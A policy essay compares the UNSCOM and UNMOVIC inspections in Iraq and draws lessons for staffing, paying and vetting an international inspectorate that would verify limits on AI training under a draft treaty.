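Iraq still accused the inspectors of spying, even though UNMOVIC hired them directly. In a televised speech on 6 January 2003, Saddam said they were doing "pure intelligence work", RFE/RL (2003) reported. He complained that they were compiling lists of scientists, asking workers questions with a hidden purpose and gathering information about army camps. A spokesman for the inspectors denied the accusation.

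The Council had ordered some of the work Saddam was complaining about. Resolution 1441 entitled inspectors to the names of people who had worked on Iraq's weapons programmes, and UNMOVIC had asked for these names in December. Iraq supplied about 400 but left out some people it had listed in earlier declarations.

Blix said that Iraqis still accused his staff of spying "from time to time". Iraq acted on these accusations much less than in the 1990s, when it expelled UNSCOM's Americans. In 2003 it expelled nobody and kept its sites open. But with an American army gathering nearby, Saddam might have tolerated UNSCOM's inspectors too.

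American officials admitted using UNSCOM's inspectors for their own intelligence, but no government is known to have admitted doing so with UNMOVIC's. This is a better reason to think that the new system worked, though it is not proof, since UNMOVIC did not check backgrounds and a successful spy would have stayed hidden. Without such an admission, Iraq's accusation against UNMOVIC lacked the official confirmation that had made the charge against UNSCOM so damaging.

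### The critics in Washington

Some of the harshest criticism of the inspectors came from Americans. On 9 March 2003 Rice said on television that the IAEA had "missed" Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, 1995 and 1998. She was warning viewers against too quickly accepting the agency's finding that Iraq had not revived the programme.

Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, accepted part of the criticism about 1991. The agency's inspectors had been confined to declared sites before the Gulf War and had not known about the secret ones, but neither had the CIA. The crash programme that came to light in 1995 had already failed in 1991. He had no idea what Rice's reference to 1998 meant. Her argument was reasonable as a general warning, since an agency that has missed one secret programme may miss another, but in this case the agency was right.

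The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows how inspectors could outperform intelligence analysts. American officials thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A US Army intelligence centre had advised that ground-to-ground rockets did not need tubes of such a high specification. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* recounts how the IAEA's nuclear inspectors taught themselves about small rockets, then examined Iraq's purchase records, factories and stocks. They concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and the Survey Group later agreed. Being able to visit the factory was a great advantage, and partly made up for the inspectors' inexperience with rockets.

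Other attacks were aimed at Blix personally. In June 2003 he said that detractors in Washington had "planted nasty things in the media", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix* (2003). Arab News' *Blix Accuses US of Smear Campaign* (2003) reported him saying that the Bush administration had "leaned on us" towards the end and that American officials had wanted more damning language in his reports. Fox News' *Blix Denies Report He Called U.S. Officials Bastards* reported that he then said his insults referred to private individuals, not the administration, but that the Guardian, which had interviewed him, stood by its story. His account of who was behind the attacks is therefore uncertain.

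If officials pressured Blix, it does not seem to have worked. He refused to tell the Council either that Iraq had banned weapons or that it had none. Washington could not punish him by withdrawing American inspectors, as it could have at UNSCOM, because they now worked for him. Complaints from both Baghdad and Washington suggest that neither government thought it controlled the inspectors, though they do not prove that UNMOVIC was impartial.

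### Whether the success is overstated

Findlay writes that UNMOVIC "succeeded in verifying" that Iraq had essentially disarmed. Some scholars think this exaggerates what inspectors can establish, and Blix's statements support that view. UNMOVIC never certified that Iraq was disarmed, and Blix said in June 2003 that he would not have been surprised if American troops had found banned weapons. His inspectors also missed the equipment that Kay later described. They were backed by the threat of an invasion, which few inspectorates will have and no government can keep up for years.

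UNMOVIC's failure to find anything was good evidence against the large programmes that the United States and Britain had claimed Iraq had, but poor evidence against a few hidden boxes. Suppose Iraq had 1,000 plausible hiding places, and UNMOVIC picked its 411 sites from them at random and always recognised a weapon. If Iraq had used only one hiding place, the inspectors would have had a 59 per cent chance of missing it. If it had used ten, the chance of missing them all would have been 0.589¹⁰, or about one in 200. These odds are only illustrative, because the figure of 1,000 is invented and real inspectors do not choose sites at random.

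Defenders of the inspections reply that the Survey Group searched for much longer and did not overturn UNMOVIC's findings. They can also point to the history of Iraq's missile work. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq tried to hide some missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped them once monitoring began. It resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Sanctions cannot easily explain this pattern because they were in force throughout, though weakening by the end.

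UNMOVIC did not verify Iraq's disarmament, as the sceptics rightly say, but its inspectors had not claimed to. Their caution was one of their main strengths. They treated missing records as an unanswered question, while American and British intelligence agencies too often took them as a sign of hidden weapons.

### The two commissions compared

The dates and access figures in this table are the firmest evidence, though the access figures partly reflect the threat of invasion. The other entries depend more on judgement.

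| Criterion | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of start | First inspection about two months after its creation | First inspection 19 days after resolution 1441, but almost three years after its creation | Measured |
| Expertise | Excellent at first, less consistent later | Better trained, but with fewer veterans | Judged |
| Continuity | A small core returned often; many others came briefly | Longer contracts in New York, but only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff | Judged, using UNMOVIC's estimate |
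| Access | Repeated refusals and delays | No site refused in 731 inspections | Measured |
| Accuracy | Exposed the biological programme, but could not establish what remained | Found no stockpile, as the Survey Group later did, but left the main questions open | Partly measured, against later findings |
| Perceived impartiality | Lost the trust of Iraq, Russia and China | Faced accusations from Iraq and some Americans, but no known official confirmation of spying by its staff | Judged |

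## Staffing an independent AI inspectorate

Anyone who sets up an AI inspectorate will have to decide who employs the inspectors and who learns what they find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) touch on both questions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would stop every country from building such AI until researchers know how to build it safely.

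The treaty's main limit is on training, the computation that creates an AI model. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires permission for runs of more than 10²² operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, must keep it in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

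A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. The Executive Council above it would at first have only two members, the United States and China. They would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years and pay its regular budget, and each could veto its decisions.

### What the proposals say about inspectors

| Question | Answer in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Who approves a training run above 10²² operations? | Inspectors representing the United States and China, in writing and at the site |
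| Who works inside high-risk research organisations? | Auditors provided by the United States and China |
| Who picks the team for a surprise inspection of a suspected site? | The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors |
| Who receives the results? | The United States and China receive everything |
| Who employs and pays the inspectors? | Not stated |
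| May governments or companies lend them? | Not stated |
| May they own shares in AI companies? | Not stated |
| Where may they work afterwards? | Not stated |

The draft leaves many details to unwritten annexes, which could supply the missing answers, but UNSCOM's history suggests that negotiators should settle those details early. The draft mentions UNSCOM only as a precedent for using force, noting that Iraq's defiance of the inspectors led to the 1998 bombing.

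Inspectors who represent the United States and China would resemble UNSCOM's seconded experts more than UNMOVIC's international civil servants, except that nobody would claim they were neutral. A good precedent is the nuclear treaties of 1987 and 1991, which let American and Soviet inspectors check each other's weapons so that neither side had to trust a third party. This arrangement suits two rivals of similar strength, but it is much less fair to a French or Indian company, which would need written permission from representatives of two foreign governments whose companies compete with it.

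*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests testing independence by asking who can remove a member and who pays them. The paper proposes a much smaller body, which would judge AI companies' answers about who controls them and would not inspect models, but the test also works for inspectors. The director-general in the draft treaty depends on two governments for both money and tenure. Neither could dismiss the director-general alone, because the Council acts only when both agree. For the same reason, either could block a second term or the next budget.

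Political interest in inspection has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council on AI that week. A few days later, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argued that AI arms control will fail unless countries can check each other's commitments. Martin and Kelly (2026) are fairly optimistic about the technical side. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can independently audit limits on how companies develop AI.

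### How AI differs from Iraq

UNSCOM found its weapons specialists in government laboratories, but most people who know how to train an advanced AI model work for companies. In a draft paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They counted 2,708 contributors listed by six companies for one model each, with 2,164 at three American companies and 544 at three Chinese companies. They also quote David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive training run.

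Staffing an inspectorate of 60 entirely from Luan's 150 people would take 40 per cent of them. Not all the inspectors would need to be that good, because counting chips or checking sales records takes much less skill. But a company could disguise a forbidden training run as something harmless, much as Iraq disguised Al Hakam as a pesticide plant, so the inspectorate would need at least a few people able to recognise such a run.

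Such people may feel loyal to a company as well as a country. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars staff from taking a company's instructions, but it does not bar companies from trying to influence staff. An AI treaty would have to require governments to bar their companies from doing so.

AI companies' secrets are also more useful to competitors than most of what UNSCOM saw. Even a model's ordinary answers are valuable. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. The agencies said the companies had made millions of requests to American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's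 knowledge, and had greatly shortened their own development times.

The agencies accept that distillation can be a legitimate research technique, and their advisory gives only the American side. Even if some of its charges are wrong, a government that believes the advisory will not want a Chinese inspector to read an American company's training code, which reveals much more than the model's answers do.

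The advisory could also cause a more practical problem, because it recommends that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. An inspector who sends a model thousands of test questions could look like a distiller, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that they were getting the same answers as everyone else.

Some of the secrets concern national security. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, although they said there was no immediate threat to the public. An inspector working at either company at the time could have come across these findings. Any intelligence service would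 have wanted to hear about them, because knowing which kind of cipher is weak would help its codebreakers decide where to start.

Nobody could put the United States or China under the kind of pressure that opened Iraq's sites to UNMOVIC. Under the draft treaty, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has agreed to the inspection by consensus. Either of the two founding members could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, even if the inspectors had better contracts.

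### Hiring or borrowing

The case for borrowing experts is stronger in AI than it was in Iraq because knowledge of AI goes out of date so quickly. An inspector who left a laboratory two years ago might not know what to look for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so after two years a training run would need only a ninth as much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many places, could make verification much harder.

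Hiring is also slow and uncertain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 news report that the European Union was struggling to recruit for the safety unit of its AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. A new international body might find recruitment even harder, because the EU could offer stable jobs in an established institution. Total staff numbers can mislead because they may include people who do other work. According to the paper, only two of the AI Office's six units enforce the rules on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Germany proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body, whose duties would include running a help desk for companies.

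The argument against borrowing inspectors is that the lender chooses whom to send and keeps control of that person's career. UNSCOM's lenders sent less experienced people over time, and AI companies would have an even stronger reason to keep their best researchers, because lending them would give competitors an advantage. A borrowed inspector would also know that her next promotion depended on a company with a financial interest in her findings.

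A reasonable compromise would be for the inspectorate to hire its own staff on fixed contracts of about four years and give them regular time to catch up on research. Borrowed experts could teach them. University researchers could join a roster, as UNMOVIC's outside specialists did, though many academics may also have research funding or consulting work from AI companies.

An inspectorate of 60 people could continuously watch only a few sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, so keeping one inspector at a site day and night takes just over five people. Keeping an American and a Chinese inspector there together takes just over ten. Doing this at five sites would leave about eight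 of the 60 people for everything else.

Inspectors could cover more sites if they did not have to be present all the time. The United States stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and at that rate 60 people could cover 30 data centres. They would have to rely on cameras and other instruments at night.

### Paying the inspectors

Paying AI researchers enough to recruit them as inspectors would be expensive by UN standards but cheap by the standards of the industry they would inspect. If each of the 60 inspectors earned $1 million a year, a guess at what might attract a senior researcher, the total would be $60 million. That would buy about 1,900 H100 chips at 2025 prices, and a single large data centre can hold 100,000 of them.

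Such salaries would far exceed what other UN officials earn, and member states would have to defend them at home. They might also attract the mercenary recruits Hatt warned about. The inspectorate could limit these problems by paying market rates only to the few staff who need to understand how companies train their most advanced models.

Some researchers would accept much lower pay because they consider the work important. But many of them would probably already be worried about AI, and a company that disliked their findings could call them biased, so an inspectorate should not rely too heavily on idealism. It also should not let a government or a laboratory top up an inspector's pay, because that would bring back the dependence that direct hiring was meant to remove.

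A strict treaty would make recruitment easier. Scher and colleagues expect that some AI researchers would lose their jobs if governments banned their work, and they point to a centre set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful research. An inspectorate could hire some of the AI researchers who lost their jobs. Under a weaker agreement that let companies continue the research, it would have to compete with them for staff.

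### Shares, past employers and later jobs

An inspector's shares could influence her more than her salary. If she owned $2 million of stock in a company and an unfavourable report cut the share price by 10 per cent, she would lose $200,000. If she instead owned shares in a competitor, she might profit from a harsh report.

This can matter even if she is honest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a 2006 article on financial auditors in which Don Moore and colleagues call the problem "moral seduction". The phrase aptly describes how people can come to favour whoever benefits them without deciding to, and it also fits the unconscious national bias that Tucker saw at UNSCOM.

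Disclosure is the least demanding remedy for conflicts of interest. Inspectors would list their shares, consulting work, past employers and any work for an intelligence service. But inspected companies could use the list to attack individual inspectors, and disclosure does not remove the conflict, because inspectors would still own the shares they declared.

Making inspectors sell their shares removes the conflict, but it could deter good candidates, especially if they expected the price to rise or if the shares were hard to sell. The inspectorate could give new recruits a year to sell and, until then, keep them away from any company whose shares they still held. Putting the shares in a trust would not help much, because the inspector would still know which company they were in.

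A rule against inspecting a former employer would be easy to apply in a large and varied staff. If 40 of 60 inspectors came equally from five companies, each company would have supplied eight, and the other 52 could still inspect it. The rule would be harder to apply in small specialities. If only four inspectors understood a certain type of chip and three had worked for the company that designed it, the fourth would have to do all the work on that chip at the company. Some former employees would also be the most likely to notice that something was missing, so the inspectorate might let them suggest questions without taking part in the judgement.

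Limits on later jobs are harder to design. An inspector who hopes to join a laboratory next year has a reason to treat it leniently now, and a laboratory could hire her for what she knows about its competitors. But few young researchers would join the inspectorate if it meant leaving the industry for good. The inspectorate could instead bar inspectors from working for an AI company for a year after they leave, and keep paying them during that year. The field changes so fast that much of what they knew would lose its value in that time. If each of the 60 inspectors stayed for four years, 15 would leave annually, and the rule would add a quarter to the salary bill.

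### Nationality and the right to refuse an inspector

Teams of mixed nationality would make it harder for one country to control an inspection and would give more governments a reason to trust the result. The draft treaty uses a narrow form of this, requiring both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each larger training run. This protects each country from a deal made without its knowledge, but it also lets either country hold up a competitor's work for commercial reasons. A third inspector from another country could help settle disagreements.

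Nationality is a poor guide to an AI expert's loyalties. AI companies recruit from all over the world, so a team of five nationalities might consist entirely of former employees of one American company. An inspectorate should consider past employers as well as nationalities when it chooses inspectors. This would mean losing some experience, as UNMOVIC did.

Powerful states would also want to be able to refuse particular inspectors, as states already can with the IAEA. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency gives the state each proposed inspector's name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board.

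Iran used this right in September 2023, when it withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors. They made up about a third of the core group working there, according to Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general. The inspections could continue, but with fewer of the people who knew Iran's plants best.

States probably would not sign an AI treaty without some right to refuse inspectors, and they may have good reasons to use it, such as evidence that someone is a spy. The draft treaty handles this fairly well by having the technical body keep lists of inspectors whom states have approved in advance. A state would then have to object before it knew which site the inspectors wanted to see. The treaty could also limit refusals, but the limit should apply to each speciality separately. An overall limit of 10 per cent a year would let a state reject six of 60 inspectors, and those six might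 include everyone who understood a certain technique.

No such limit would help against a state that shuts everyone out. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* reports that Iran expelled inspectors who had spent years there and removed the agency's cameras, which made much of the inspectors' knowledge obsolete. The Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* reports that the agency has since been unable to monitor the whole programme.

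NEI Magazine quoted a milder account from Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief. He said that routine inspections were continuing at sites that had not been attacked, but that the IAEA could not claim a right to inspect the bombed sites until it had rules for doing so. As in Iraq in 1998, an attack meant to stop a weapons programme made it harder for inspectors to find out what was left.

### Sharing intelligence

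The draft treaty reverses UNMOVIC's one-way rule. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues think that neither country would accept a treaty it could not verify for itself, and they may well be right. Sharing equally with both countries would also prevent a monopoly like the one the United States had from March 1998 over UNSCOM's intercepts.

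Other countries would have less reason to like this, because they would have to report their training code and data to the technical body, and the draft is unclear about how much of this the two powers could see. One article denies governments access to models they did not train, and another has inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. Both are hard to reconcile with a duty to hand over all information.

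The treaty also allows military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. It requires countries to register the locations of their chips, and Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips in fewer places would make them easier to disable. In 1998, Iraq could only suspect that inspections had helped to choose targets. Under this treaty, a government would know from the start that the locations it reported could be used that way. This might deter cheating, but it would also give a government that feared an attack a reason to hide some of its chips.

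A strict one-way rule would have drawbacks. An AI inspectorate would depend heavily on tips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. It argues for leaving spying to those agencies, because they have decades of experience and because an international body with its own spies would be a new danger to every state. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones, but they would have to trust whatever those services chose to tell them.

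The inspectorate could instead share its conclusions but not the underlying material, such as training code, logs and interview notes. It would tell every member whether a site had broken the rules, and tell a government that sent a tip whether the tip was correct. The United States and China might find this too little, but they could still send their own inspectors to watch, provided those inspectors took nothing away. The draft already forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site.

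The inspectorate would also have to protect its own messages. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found do not affect the newest American encryption standards, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. An inspectorate that kept using older encryption could not be sure that outsiders weren't reading its reports.

### Who builds the monitoring devices

Inspectors would need devices to monitor the chips when they were away. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. In a data centre, instruments could measure power, heat and network traffic. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so network records can help show which is happening. More ambitious devices would sit on the chips themselves and could even switch them off remotely.

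A hidden function in such a device could do far more harm than the antennas in UNSCOM's camera system, for example by copying a valuable model or shutting down another country's data centre. Under the draft, the technical body would develop monitoring technology with help from member states. This would keep any one government from controlling the design, but the body would have to compete for engineers as well as inspectors. Governments or companies could build the devices sooner and probably better, but they would also have the best opportunity to tamper with them. Even an independent design would depend on suppliers, since TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

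The inspected state should be able to check the devices before the inspectorate installs them. The inspectorate could deliver 20 identical devices and let the state choose ten to take apart. If someone had tampered with two of the 20, the chance that the state would pick neither is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24 per cent. If someone had tampered with all 20, the state would find tampering in every device it took apart, provided its engineers could recognise it. An unwanted circuit in a chip is much harder to find than an antenna in a cabinet.

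Secure devices on the chips may also take years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for the better versions. Until then, an agreement would have to rely more on people.

### A specialist on loan from a laboratory

Suppose an American laboratory offers to lend a 60-person inspectorate an expert in large training runs for one year. The inspectorate badly needs her skills. The rules below, which no existing treaty contains, are one way to use her skills safely.

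| Material | May she see it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her own laboratory's models, code and sites | No | She would be judging her employer |
| Other laboratories' code and training methods | No | She will soon return to a competitor |
| Records of chips, power and network traffic | Yes, without company names | They can show that training is going on without revealing the method |
| Tips from governments | Only what a task requires | She cannot reveal a source she does not know |
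| Published models and practice data | Yes | She can use them to teach other inspectors |

An inspector on loan from an AI laboratory would take instructions only from her team leader at the inspectorate. The inspectorate would pay her full salary, while the laboratory would keep her job open and pay her nothing. The laboratory would promise not to ask about her work, and she would have to report any attempt. She would still own shares in the laboratory and expect to return there, so a contract could not make her as independent as a permanent inspector might be.

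After leaving, she would still have a duty to protect confidential information for as long as it remained secret. She would spend six months on paid leave before returning to her laboratory, and would not work for another year on any subject where she had seen confidential records. The inspectorate would log every file she opened. If a competitor's secret later turned up at her laboratory, investigators could check whether she had seen it. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. An AI inspectorate would need its members to pass similar laws, because it would have no courts of its own.

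These rules would keep her out of every laboratory, where her skills would be most useful. If ten of the 60 inspectors were on the same terms, a sixth of the staff could not enter the most important buildings. She could still show colleagues what a training run looks like in network records, help them write questions for a laboratory's engineers and explain which answers would be suspicious.

To use a laboratory's employee as an inspector, the inspectorate would have to persuade her to resign, sell her shares and sign a four-year contract. She could then visit the other laboratories and perhaps, after two years, her old one. Her employer would be much less likely to suggest this, and she might well refuse.
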